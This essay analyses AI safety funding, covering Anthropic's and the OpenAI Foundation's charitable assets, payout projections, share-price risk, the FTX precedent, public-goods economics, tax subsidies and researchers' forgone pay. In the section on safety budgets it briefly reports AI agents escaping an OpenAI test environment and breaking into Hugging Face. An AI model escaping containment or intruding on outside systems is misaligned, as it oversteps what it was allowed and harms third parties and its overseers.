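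Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the total, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the share price above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start paying out money.

Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match are worth $156 billion in total at $95 a share. The figures below are recalculated at the offer price.

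| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | What could delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | Founders can revoke it |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No payment schedule |
| Company match for employee gifts | $46bn | Depends on employees donating their shares |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20bn | Limits on selling and giving, mostly until spring 2027 |

The total is about $248 billion. Its value falls by about $3 billion every time the share price drops by a dollar.

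### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI, so its wealth does not depend on donors fulfilling pledges. Its stake of roughly 26 percent was worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at around $850 billion earlier this year.

The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is less than half a percent of the value of its stake. The AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June, worth $130 million or more, come to about 0.06 percent.

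Even the $1 billion might not reach working charities this year. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the foundation could legally meet its target by moving money into a donor-advised fund. Berger, debating him, doubted that it would do this. He expects US law eventually to treat the organization as a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5 percent of its assets a year. On a $220 billion stake, that would be $11 billion, eleven times what it plans to spend in 2026.

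### Ransohoff's projection

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the money Anthropic's founders and employees are expected to give together amount to $370 billion. She assumes donors will pay out 10 percent of it a year, or $37 billion. TNW reports that she thought the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

The calculation multiplies two numbers, so an error in either one changes the result by the same proportion. The last column of the table below is based on the illustrative assumption that 5 percent of the giving goes to AI safety.

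| Charitable assets | Paid out each year | Yearly giving | AI safety's share at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $740bn | 13.5% | $100bn | $5.0bn |
| $370bn | 10% | $37bn | $1.85bn |
| $370bn | 5% | $18.5bn | $0.93bn |
| $185bn | 5% | $9.3bn | $0.46bn |
| $370bn | 1.5% | $5.6bn | $0.28bn |

In Ransohoff's main case, 5 percent would be enough to double the AI safety funding expected for 2026. With a payout of 1.5 percent, the same 5 percent would increase that funding by only about 15 percent.

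The assets have probably grown since May. Anthropic's part comes to $248 billion at the offer price, including the Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October. With the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the total is close to $470 billion. But much of the increase comes from a higher share price, which could fall again.

Berger thinks her numbers are reasonable as rough estimates, and that 10 percent a year is plausible because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones. His main doubt is that both numbers depend on two companies whose values could swing widely. A surge on this scale would also be unprecedented, so he finds the first few years especially hard to predict. When Smith asked how large Coefficient itself might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea".

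Reich is more worried that donors will be slow to give the money away. In earlier waves of new wealth, he says, rich people gave away only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Private foundations can pay out as little as 5 percent, and donor-advised funds have no required payout. The firms that run those funds earn fees on the balance, so they gain when donors wait. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports give about 15 to 20 percent but pointed out that they don't break the figure down by fund. Some donors may empty their funds quickly while others leave the money there for life.

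The 1.5 percent row is a pessimistic case, because Reich's figure describes giving by wealthy people in general, while Ransohoff's 10 percent applies to money already meant for charity. The rate could be lower still, since the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend less than 1.5 percent of its assets in 2026.

Reich says the projection could also be too low. Donors who believe that AI will transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend before it does. If they act on that belief, they could give away much more than 10 percent a year.

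### How little of it need go to AI safety

None of these donors has to fund AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' pledge in an essay in January, where he stressed the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders could fulfil the pledge by giving only to anti-poverty causes. At least one of them plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury Secretary.

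Anthropic itself has set aside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Public Benefit Fund may pay particular groups of people directly, which could include workers AI has harmed.

Money that reaches Coefficient Giving may not go to AI safety either. About half of the $2 billion it expects to give away in 2026 is for global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Berger expects new donors to defer to existing organizations like his well under half the time. Some safety groups also restrict whose money they accept. METR, for instance, turns down money from AI companies and their executives.

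But the field is so small that even a little interest from these donors would change it substantially. Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety giving, and many of Anthropic's staff have ties to people who work on AI safety. One percent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

### Who pays when AI shares become grants

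AI industry money for small safety organizations can come from a company, its current shareholders or its former shareholders, and the source affects how long the funding lasts.

Anthropic has given $40 million of its own cash this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company's management made the decision, and every shareholder bore a small part of the cost.

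If a founder donates existing shares, the founder pays, and the other shareholders own as much of the company as before.

Current shareholders bear the cost of the employee match because the company issues new shares to fund it. The 28 million shares it issued in October added about 0.17 percent to the existing 16.9 billion or so. An investor who had owned exactly 1 percent of Anthropic would then own about 0.998 percent, whether or not that investor wanted to give to charity. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, therefore treats the programme as a cost to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives buyers some warning by stating that the company must weigh their financial interests against a public benefit.

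Former shareholders give away cash from shares they have sold. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale in which employees could sell at the equivalent of $25.91 a share. The price has since more than tripled, so anyone who set that money aside for charity missed the rise, but a crash would not shrink the gift. Money from any Facebook shares that Moskovitz and Tuna have sold is also protected from a fall in the share price. Shares they still own are exposed, and because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, some of the older money may depend more on the AI industry than it appears to.

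### What happens to safety budgets if AI shares fall

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. Philanthropic funding allowed Redwood to do this kind of work.

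TNW argues that scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If donors fund grants with AI shares, a fall in the share price shrinks the budget for that work. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from donors who give away a fixed fraction of their AI shares each year. If those shares lose half their value, the group loses $3 million, or 30 percent of its budget. A donor who had already sold the shares could keep giving as before.

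Tallinn counts this same link in favour of his investments, because he expects AI shares to be valuable when AI is advancing quickly and safety work is most urgent. TNW's concern is that the shares could collapse while the danger remains, and which of them is right depends on why share prices move.

Tallinn's hedge works as he hopes if shares fall because AI progress has stalled, since there is less danger and a smaller safety budget does less harm. It works badly if shares fall because borrowing has become expensive or a competitor has taken Anthropic's customers, since the models may be advancing as fast as ever. The worst case is a serious accident that frightens investors, because safety groups would lose money just when they had the most to investigate.

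In Anthropic's first days of trading, its share price moved for reasons that had little to do with AI risk. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6 percent, but Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4 percent. Over the first three sessions, the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match dropped by $12 billion, more than six times the AI safety funding that Manifund expects for all of 2026.

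Most of today's safety money is less closely tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 13 percent of the 2026 total on Manifund's list, and Coefficient's money still comes mainly from the Facebook fortune. Two- or three-year grants also give groups time to adjust. Groups would depend much more on AI companies' fortunes if the new donors replaced the old ones, or if groups hired staff based on pledges.

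Donors can weaken this tie by selling early and diversifying, but the rules of Anthropic's listing limit how soon they can sell. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5 percent of the company must wait up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day.

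### The FTX precedent

AI safety groups have lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded them through a grantmaker called the Future Fund. FTX also bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in the AI company Anthropic.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the grants it had promised were never paid. Some people had already left their jobs to start safety organizations, which then had to compete with established ones for the remaining money. Groups that had already received grants faced clawbacks, in which the people winding up a bankrupt company demand its payments back to repay its creditors. A charity could owe money it had already spent on salaries. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

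Donors' Anthropic wealth could vanish in a similar way before it reaches anyone, because so much of it depends on one share price. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of an AI bubble. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Early analyst estimates range from a fair value of $92 a share to a two-year target of $155.

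The Future Fund's grants could be clawed back because of the fraud behind them, but Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back the employees' gifts even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A group could keep what it had already been paid and would lose only future grants.

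Anthropic also has a real business, with revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, and its share price is public. Grantees can see the price fall and cut their plans before the money runs out, which the Future Fund's grantees had little chance to do. The money would also come from thousands of employees as well as seven founders, so one person's crime or change of mind could not end all the funding. But their fortunes are in the same stock, so a crash would hit them all at once.

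## Whose contribution a donated dollar is

A grant can begin as shares in Facebook or Anthropic and end as a researcher's salary. The pass-through view credits the contribution to the person along the way who gives up money that could have bought something else. The standard economic model of private giving supports this view and also shows when it fails.

### A model of who gives

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, study people who divide their wealth between themselves and a shared good, each taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. A convenient version gives each person the utility

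(1 − α)·ln(x) + α·ln(G),

where x is what the person keeps, G is the total that everyone gives, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about the shared good.

The last dollar a person keeps is worth (1 − α)/x, and a donated dollar is worth α/G. Anyone who gives will keep adjusting the gift until the two are equal, which happens when

x = G(1 − α)/α.

The giver's wealth does not appear in this formula, so all contributors keep the same amount for themselves and donate the rest. Anyone with less than that amount gives nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove more generally that if people have the same preferences, all contributors end up equally well off, and everyone below a certain level of wealth gives nothing.

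Suppose α is 0.1, so each contributor keeps nine times the total donated. One person has $1,000 and ten others have $50 each. The rich person gives $100 and keeps $900, which is nine times $100. The others would each need more than $900 before they gave anything. To someone with $50, a dollar kept is worth 18 times as much as a dollar given.

The rich person has two thirds of the group's wealth and pays the whole cost. An extra dollar contributed is worth $1 to her and about 5.6 cents to each of the others, so she gets about 64 percent of the benefit. She overcontributes relative to both her share of the wealth and her share of the benefit, but the group still falls short of the efficient total of 150.

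A nonprofit with no money of its own now joins the group. The rich person gives it 40 of her 100, and it spends all 40 on the same work she would have paid for directly, so the total is still 100. On paper, the nonprofit covers 40 percent of the cost while holding none of the group's wealth. That looks extraordinarily generous, but the rich person still keeps 900 and nobody else has given up anything. This is the formal case for the pass-through view.

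The result would be different if the 40 belonged to the nonprofit, perhaps because it had sold a building. The rich person would see that the nonprofit already had 40 and cut her own gift to 64, for a total of 104. The nonprofit spends 40 in both cases, so we can't tell from its spending alone who bears the cost.

### Why moving money between givers changes nothing

The pass-through result is closely related to a theorem in Warr (1983), *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. Warr showed that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total amount contributed unchanged, even if the two have different tastes.

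The proof uses the fact that what each contributor keeps depends on prices and on G, but not directly on their own income. Adding up all the contributors' budgets combines their incomes into a single sum. The resulting equation determines G from total income alone, so how that income is divided doesn't affect G. If a dollar moves from one contributor to another, the first gives a dollar less and the second gives a dollar more.

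Two people with 1,000 each and an α of 0.1 would give about 52.6 each, or 105.3 together. If one transfers 40 to the other, the richer person gives 92.6 and the poorer gives 12.6, for the same total of 105.3. A grant to a nonprofit that keeps nothing for itself is an extreme case of the same adjustment. The nonprofit's spending rises by the full grant, and the donor's direct spending falls by the same amount. Faias and colleagues report that Antonio Villanacci and Ünal Zenginobuz reached similar conclusions in a 2012 model that includes a nonprofit financed entirely by donations.

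The example also links neutrality to the exploitation hypothesis. After the transfer, the richer person has only 8 percent more wealth than the poorer one but gives more than seven times as much, because both keep the same amount. *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash* (Buchholz, Cornes and Peters 2004) traces the "exploitation of the rich by the poor" among countries to this neutrality.

Warr's theorem applies only if everyone affected already contributes and nobody loses more than they were giving. If one of the two people loses 100 to the other instead of 40, that person has 900 left and stops giving. The other now has 1,100 and gives 110, so the total rises.

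The theorem also assumes a single public good. AI safety includes research on controlling models, tests of what they can do, and policy work, and money for one may not replace money for another. Faias and colleagues describe a later result that neutrality can still hold across several goods if enough contributors support more than one of them. Suppose one donor funds only control research, another funds only testing, and a third funds both. If income moves from the first donor to the second, the third can shift money from testing to control research and restore the original funding for each. Coefficient Giving, which funds many kinds of safety work, could be such a third donor.

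The theorem has some experimental support. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory test in which researchers unexpectedly redistributed income within groups. Total giving did not change, whether incomes became more or less equal. But participants adjusted their individual gifts by less than the theory predicts, so the evidence is stronger for the prediction about total giving than for the individual behaviour that is supposed to produce it.

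### Where the model fails

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, points out that under the model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Many people of ordinary means donate to charity, so he concludes that the model has "little, if any, predictive power".

AI safety funding raises the same difficulty. If Moskovitz's household were the only giver and gave $1 billion of its roughly $10 billion fortune, and everyone shared its preferences, nobody with less than about $9 billion would give anything. Yet Manifund counts hundreds of other funders, including a $500 donor. Comparing a year's giving with lifetime wealth is crude, but no reasonable adjustment would lower the $9 billion threshold enough to include them. Other donors must care more about AI safety than Moskovitz's household does, or get something else from giving.

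One possibility is warm-glow giving, in which donors enjoy the act of giving as well as its results. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, shows that such donors do not treat someone else's gift as a full substitute for their own. Suppose the rich person in the example still has 1,000 but now divides the weight she puts on giving equally between the total and her own gift, so her utility is 0.9·ln(x) + 0.05·ln(G) + 0.05·ln(g), where g is her gift. If she is the only donor, she still gives 100. If a nonprofit contributes 40 of its own money, she gives about 85, and the total reaches 125. Without the warm glow, the total would be 104.

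Warm glow weakens Warr's neutrality result much more than it weakens the pass-through view. A donor who enjoys giving still pays for the grant. But the route of a gift may affect its size, since someone might give more to found a laboratory than to add to an anonymous pool. The donor also gets private satisfaction from giving, so the dollar amount overstates what the donor sacrifices for others.

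Differences in skill are a more direct problem. In *Aggregative Public Good Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2003) let the cost of producing the public good vary between contributors. Moving income from a high-cost contributor to a low-cost one then increases the total amount of the good and makes everyone better off, provided the same people keep contributing. The total can rise even if the contributors' combined income falls.

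If a nonprofit can do safety research for half what it would cost the donor, she still gives 100, but the money produces 200 units of safety instead of 100. Although she pays for all of it, half exists only because of the nonprofit's skill.

Being more skilled can also lead a person to carry more of the burden. In an example based on Cornes and Hartley's, two people have the same income and care equally about the shared good, but one needs twice as much money to produce a unit of it. The less skilled person gives nothing, and the other spends half her income on the good. If the less skilled person's cost then falls to the other's level, each spends a third of her income. The group produces more, but the newly skilled person is worse off because her partner can now rely on her to contribute, and she can no longer free-ride.

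Many AI safety donors could not do the research themselves, and the researchers could not do it without money for salaries and computing. If removing either would lose the whole result, each could claim 100 percent of the credit, for a total of 200 percent. The pass-through view avoids this problem because it concerns only who gave up the money.

### Three ways to credit a grant

Open Philanthropy recommended a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research, and Good Ventures paid it. Who gets credit for that money depends on the attribution rule. A spender rule credits Redwood, while a payer rule (look-through attribution) credits Moskovitz and Tuna. A counterfactual rule credits each party with what would have been lost without that party.

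The third rule requires assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that without the couple, other donors would have given Redwood $3 million, and that without Redwood, the couple would have funded another group that achieved half as much per dollar.

| Rule | Credit to Redwood | Credit to Moskovitz and Tuna | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spent the money | $10.70m | $0 | $10.70m |
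| Who paid | $0 | $10.70m | $10.70m |
| What would have been lost without each | $5.35m | $7.70m | $13.05m |

The counterfactual credits add up to more than the grant because Redwood and its donors depend on each other. When donors can replace one another, the credits add up to less than they gave. In the earlier example, two people with 1,000 each give 105.3 in total. If one of them disappeared, the other would raise her gift to 100, so the counterfactual rule credits each with only about 5.3, and the two together with about a tenth of what they gave.

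A donor choosing between grants should use the counterfactual rule, because paying for something that would have happened anyway achieves nothing. But that rule can't be used to divide up a bill, because the shares it assigns need not add up to the total. The payer rule is best for questions about burden-sharing, which concern who has less left to spend on other things. The spender rule is useful for finding where the field's staff and expertise are.

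The payer rule needs a place to stop, however. Advertisers paid Facebook, which made Moskovitz's shares valuable, and customers paid the advertisers. A sensible stopping point is the last party free to use the money for something else. Moskovitz and Tuna could have bought property or funded only malaria prevention. Redwood could not have done either with a grant for safety research, although a group with unrestricted funding has some freedom to choose between projects.

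### How the OECD traces aid back to governments

Governments face the same accounting problem when they give aid through international bodies. A country that pays into the World Food Programme supports work in Sudan, but a list of its direct grants to Sudan would not show that support. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the main international statistics on aid, therefore attributes the money to the governments that supplied it.

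The OECD's *Creditor Reporting System* (2024) sets out the method. Statisticians calculate the share of an agency's core spending that goes to each recipient country, multiply that share by what a donor government paid into the agency's core budget that year, and add up the results for all agencies. If the World Food Programme spends 10 percent of its core money in Sudan and a government contributes $50 million to the core budget, that government gets credit for $5 million of aid to Sudan.

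Tracing can also show what kind of work a donor supports. ONE Campaign's *Sector imputations* gives an example of a fund that spends 60 percent of its money on education and 40 percent on health, so a donor's $10 million counts as $6 million for education and $4 million for health. The British government makes estimates by country and sector, which *UK Imputed multilateral share estimates quality report* describes as the UK's pro-rata share of each body's spending.

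The OECD's method is only an approximation. An agency may take three years or more to draw on a contribution. Core budgets are supposed to be common pools, but donors sometimes restrict how agencies can use the money they give. The calculation covers only about 20 agencies, which receive about 90 percent of the aid that governments give through international bodies.

Where a fund records the donor behind each grant, those records are better than a pro-rata estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round drew 54 percent of its money from Tallinn and 46 percent from Moskovitz. Splitting each grant in that proportion would attribute about $402,000 of FAR.AI's $875,000 to Moskovitz, but the fund's records show $771,000 from him. The same calculation would attribute nearly half of METR's recommended funding to him, although METR received nothing from him in that round.

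Under the OECD's *Official development assistance definition and coverage*, a loan to an agency's core budget counts as multilateral aid, but a loan that a government channels through the agency counts as the government's own bilateral aid. By analogy, a grant for a particular Redwood project is more clearly the donor's contribution than general support that Redwood can spend as it chooses.

The OECD records a contribution in the year the donor makes it, because its statistics are designed to measure donor effort. This rule would credit Redwood's donors with almost nothing in 2024, when the group was spending earlier gifts. It suits the OECD's purpose, but it is a poor guide to when the research happened.

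The OECD precedent gives only limited support for look-through attribution, because the OECD attributes aid to governments without dividing it further among taxpayers. In private giving, too, taxpayers may have paid part of the donor's share.

### The public's share of a private gift

A tax deduction lets donors subtract gifts from their taxable income. Suppose a donor pays income tax at 37 percent and gives away $1 million in cash. The deduction saves her $370,000 in tax, so the gift costs her $630,000 and the government loses the other $370,000.

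Donated shares can cost the public more. Suppose the donor's shares are worth $1 million, she got them for almost nothing, and the tax on capital gains is 23.8 percent. If she sold them, she would pay $238,000 and keep $762,000. If she gives them to a charity instead, nobody pays the capital gains tax, and she can still deduct the full $1 million from her income, which saves her $370,000. She ends up $392,000 worse off than if she had sold the shares, and the public gives up $608,000 in tax revenue.

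The public's share depends heavily on what the donor would otherwise have done and on how much of the deduction she can use. The rows below describe a $1 million gift at those assumed rates, with no state or local taxes.

| Gift | Cost to the donor | Cost to the public | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, no deduction | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Cash, full deduction | $630,000 | $370,000 | 37% |
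| Shares she would have sold, full deduction | $392,000 | $608,000 | 61% |
| Shares she would have sold, a quarter of the deduction usable | $669,500 | $330,500 | 33% |
| Shares she would never have sold, full deduction | $630,000 | $370,000 | 37% |

The fourth row could matter a great deal for founders, because someone who donates billions of dollars of stock may have far too little taxable income to use the whole deduction. The last row assumes that the donor would have held the shares without ever paying the gains tax, so the government loses only the value of the deduction.

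Alexander Berger told Asterisk that the effective subsidy for a donor in the top tax bracket may approach "2:1", while people who do not itemize their deductions get none. The subsidy in the third row is about 1.6 to 1. If taxpayers had covered 61 percent of Moskovitz and Tuna's $10.7 million gift to Redwood, they would have paid about $6.5 million and the couple $4.2 million. The true split depends on the couple's tax returns, which are private.

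Reich and Berger disagree about what follows from the subsidy. Reich argues that all citizens subsidize such gifts through lost tax revenue, so donors who want tax benefits should have to justify them as public policy. Berger sees donors as giving away their own money according to their own idea of the good, and thinks Reich's standard leaves too little room for individual freedom. But Berger thinks the tax treatment of donated shares gives the rich more undue influence than donor-advised funds do. The table supports Reich on who pays, since the public's share can exceed the donor's, but it doesn't show who should decide where the money goes.

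Whether the subsidy increases the total depends on where the government gets the money. In *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, the government pays for the subsidy by cutting its own spending on the same public good. A dollar gift with a 37-cent subsidy costs the donor 63 cents, but the total rises by only 63 cents because public spending falls by 37 cents. A donor who understands this gains nothing from the subsidy, so the subsidy doesn't change the total.

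That is unlikely to describe AI safety, because most of the lost tax revenue would probably have paid for something else. In that case, the subsidy makes safety work cheaper for the donor. Warr notes in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (1982) that governments can get around neutrality by changing donors' marginal incentives. Faias and colleagues also cite a model by Neslihan Uler in which giving rises with the tax rate if gifts are deductible.

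In the example with one rich person and ten poorer ones, suppose the government pays a third of the cost of every gift by taxing the ten people who give nothing. The rich person still gives up 100, but the total rises to 150, the efficient amount. The others pay 5 each, so everyone contributes a tenth of their wealth. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, in which everyone pays a share of the cost that matches what they gain from the last unit. A deduction can therefore make free-riders contribute through their taxes, even though they don't choose to give.

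The ten poorer people would still prefer the old arrangement, in which they kept their 50 and got 100 units of safety for free. Buchholz and colleagues find that everyone is better off under the Lindahl arrangement only if incomes are not too unequal or there are many contributors. In this example, 32 or more people with 50 each would be enough, because the extra safety their combined taxes paid for would outweigh the 5 each of them lost. A lower risk of AI catastrophe benefits far more people than that, so they could all gain from a small tax even though none would donate alone.

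### Does the exploitation hypothesis survive?

The pattern among individual donors looks much as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect. If the nonprofits' spending is attributed to its original source, one household supplied most of the money Manifund counted in 2025, and nearly everyone else gave nothing.

However, wealth alone does not explain who gives. At the offer price, each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion, twice Moskovitz's estimated fortune. Under the model, each founder would give about $10 billion more than Moskovitz if they all had the same preferences and could spend their wealth freely. Limits on selling shares explain part of the gap between this prediction and what the founders have given, and they may still keep their pledges. But many other billionaires could have given to AI safety for years and did not. Among individuals, then, the hypothesis holds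 mainly if "largest" means most concerned rather than richest.

It holds up less well if the group includes states and AI companies, because even a donor as large as Moskovitz has far less money than they do. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 17 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in the whole year. Berger estimates that the United States cut $40 billion a year from foreign aid in 2025, which is four times Moskovitz's entire estimated fortune.

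If governments cared about AI risk as much as he does in proportion to their resources, he would give nothing under the model. A government with $1 trillion to spend and an α of 0.1 would provide $100 billion, and nobody with less than $900 billion would add anything. If such a government instead added nothing to the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit this year, its α would be at most about 0.001, a hundredth of the value above. A government doesn't make decisions as a single person does, so this figure mainly shows how large the difference in concern would have to be.

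Manifund's list omits government programmes and company safety budgets. If these are large enough, the biggest institutions may already provide most of the funding, and the hypothesis could hold. If they are small, the theory can still explain why a worried billionaire gives more than a richer but less worried one, but it has to assume that the world's largest governments contribute little because they place so little value on the good.

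The tax deduction makes the US government's contribution larger than it looks. If Coefficient's entire $1 billion came from US donors with tax savings like those in the second and third rows of the table, the government would pay between $370 million and $608 million of it in lost revenue. That could make it one of the largest contributors to AI safety. But the exploitation hypothesis is about what members choose to pay for a shared good, and the government isn't choosing to fund AI safety, since it gives up the same revenue whether a donor supports Redwood or an opera house.

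## What small organizations contribute themselves

The best argument against the pass-through view is that grants may not cover the full cost of the people who do the work. If a researcher at Redwood works for $300,000 a year less than an AI company would pay her, she has given up money she could have spent on something else. By the view's own test, that makes her a contributor too. The credit would go to her rather than to Redwood, because Redwood gives up nothing by employing her.

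### Pay at nonprofits and AI companies

Judging by advertised salaries, researchers at some nonprofits make no financial sacrifice. *Redwood Research*, a listing on the job board of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a range of $350,000 to $850,000 for an empirical researcher. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and its *Member of Technical Staff* listing, as a job site copied it in mid-2026, gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000.

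The closest company jobs are in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The company salaries in the table are for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* jobs.

| Employer and role | Advertised salary | Midpoint | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, empirical researcher | $350,000–850,000 | $600,000 | None listed |
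| METR, research staff | $286,000–503,000 | $394,500 | None listed |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $295,000–500,000 | $397,500 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 | $425,000 | Yes |

Another copy of the Anthropic advertisement lists only $315,000 to $340,000, which would put Anthropic's midpoint below METR's. Redwood also pays well for non-research roles, offering $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT administrator.

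The pay gap is in the last column because a nonprofit can't distribute profits to owners, so it has no shares to give its staff. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Adding that to the midpoint of OpenAI's salary range gives about $1.9 million, which is $1.3 million more than Redwood's midpoint and $1.5 million more than METR's.

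The gap for a typical researcher could be much smaller, because a few very large pay packages can raise an average. It could also be larger, because the average covers all of OpenAI's staff and researchers may get more stock than their colleagues.

### The labour-donation hypothesis

If 40 people at a nonprofit each forgo $300,000 a year in pay, together they contribute $12 million a year, nearly as much as Redwood spent in 2022. If they each forgo $1.3 million, they contribute $52 million a year, well above the roughly $35 million a year that Redwood gets from its latest Coefficient grant.

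The staff don't bear the whole $12 million, because they would have paid tax on it. At a tax rate of 40 percent, they lose $7.2 million in take-home pay and governments lose $4.8 million in revenue. A pay cut therefore works like a gift that is automatically tax-deductible.

In economics, the labour-donation hypothesis is the idea that people accept lower pay because they value a nonprofit's work. Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017), in *Nonprofit Wages*, explain that it predicts lower pay only if there are more such people than nonprofit jobs. If there are too few, nonprofits also have to hire people who don't especially prefer the work and will want the market rate, and committed staff can then get that rate too.

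Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from lawyers' pay. Hirsch and colleagues review a study, based on a 1973 survey, which found that public-interest lawyers earned about 25 percent less than other lawyers with similar experience and education. In a 1996 comparison, prominent New York law firms paid new lawyers $80,000, while the American Civil Liberties Union paid $25,000.

Temple University (2025) describes a more recent test by the accounting researcher Steven Balsam and three colleagues, who studied how nonprofits responded when states raised the minimum wage. In many cases, the chief executive took a pay cut. The NonProfit Times reports that the cuts were larger for executives whom the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. That fits the hypothesis, although a board can also impose a pay cut on an unwilling executive.

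Studies of the wider workforce give the hypothesis less support. Hirsch and colleagues report that economy-wide estimates put nonprofit pay about 11 percent lower, but the gap almost disappears between workers in the same industry and occupation. They also looked at people who moved into or out of nonprofit jobs and found no substantial pay penalty.

*Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) used Florida tax records covering about 178,000 moves between nonprofit and for-profit employers. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5 percent less on average, but 80 percent of that gap reflected differences between the workers, who would have earned less at a for-profit employer too. Working at a nonprofit lowered pay by only about 1 percent on average, though by 10 percent for people near the top of the earnings distribution and 13 percent in legal aid.

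The two larger figures are the most relevant to AI safety, where salaries are high and donations pay for the work. On a salary of $400,000, they imply a loss of $40,000 to $52,000 per person, or about $2 million a year for 40 staff, far below $12 million. But the Florida records end in 2012, and probably very few of the workers in them had turned down stock worth more than $1 million a year.

### How much of the gap is a gift

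Forgone pay counts as a contribution only if the better-paid job was available. If only half of the 40 staff could have got such a job, they contribute $6 million instead of $12 million. Redwood's top salary of $850,000 suggests it competes for people with very good offers elsewhere. The share of staff who could have got a better-paid job is probably lower at groups whose staff have skills that AI companies want less.

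People may also choose a nonprofit for personal reasons. If a researcher earns $300,000 less at a nonprofit but would have given up $100,000 for the shorter hours alone, only the other $200,000 is a contribution to safety. Satisfaction from reducing AI risk does not reduce the contribution, because a researcher who enjoys the mission has still given up the money, just like a donor who enjoys giving.

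Company shares are also risky. Suppose a package of shares is equally likely to be worth $2 million or nothing. Its average value is $1 million, but a cautious person might prefer $600,000 in cash. If she takes a nonprofit job that pays $600,000 more in salary instead, she seems to give up $400,000 but doesn't consider it a sacrifice. Hirsch and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why nonprofit managers might accept lower average pay when more of it is salary.

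US tax law may also explain part of the gap. Johnston and Johnston point out that tax authorities can penalize nonprofit managers whose pay they judge unreasonable, and the board members who approved it. Boards may therefore keep top salaries down, regardless of what the managers would accept.

Larger grants are raising nonprofit pay. METR once advertised a research role at $158,000 to $276,000. In about March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000 to $450,000, and the mid-2026 range was roughly 12 to 14 percent higher than that. The rise was not steady, since another early METR advertisement already offered engineers up to $420,000. Coefficient Giving encourages higher salaries to help its grantees "compete for top talent".

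These raises shift the cost from staff to donors. If a donor funds a $200,000 raise for each of the 40 staff, the grant grows by $8 million and the value of the donated labour falls from $12 million to $4 million. The group does the same work unless the higher pay helps it hire or keep people. Some of the recent growth in AI safety grants may therefore reflect a change in who pays rather than more work.

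Rising share prices widen the gap further. Anthropic shares worth $500,000 at the price employees could get in April 2026 were worth about $1.6 million at the offer price in November, so anyone who turned them down in April gave up far more than it seemed at the time.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

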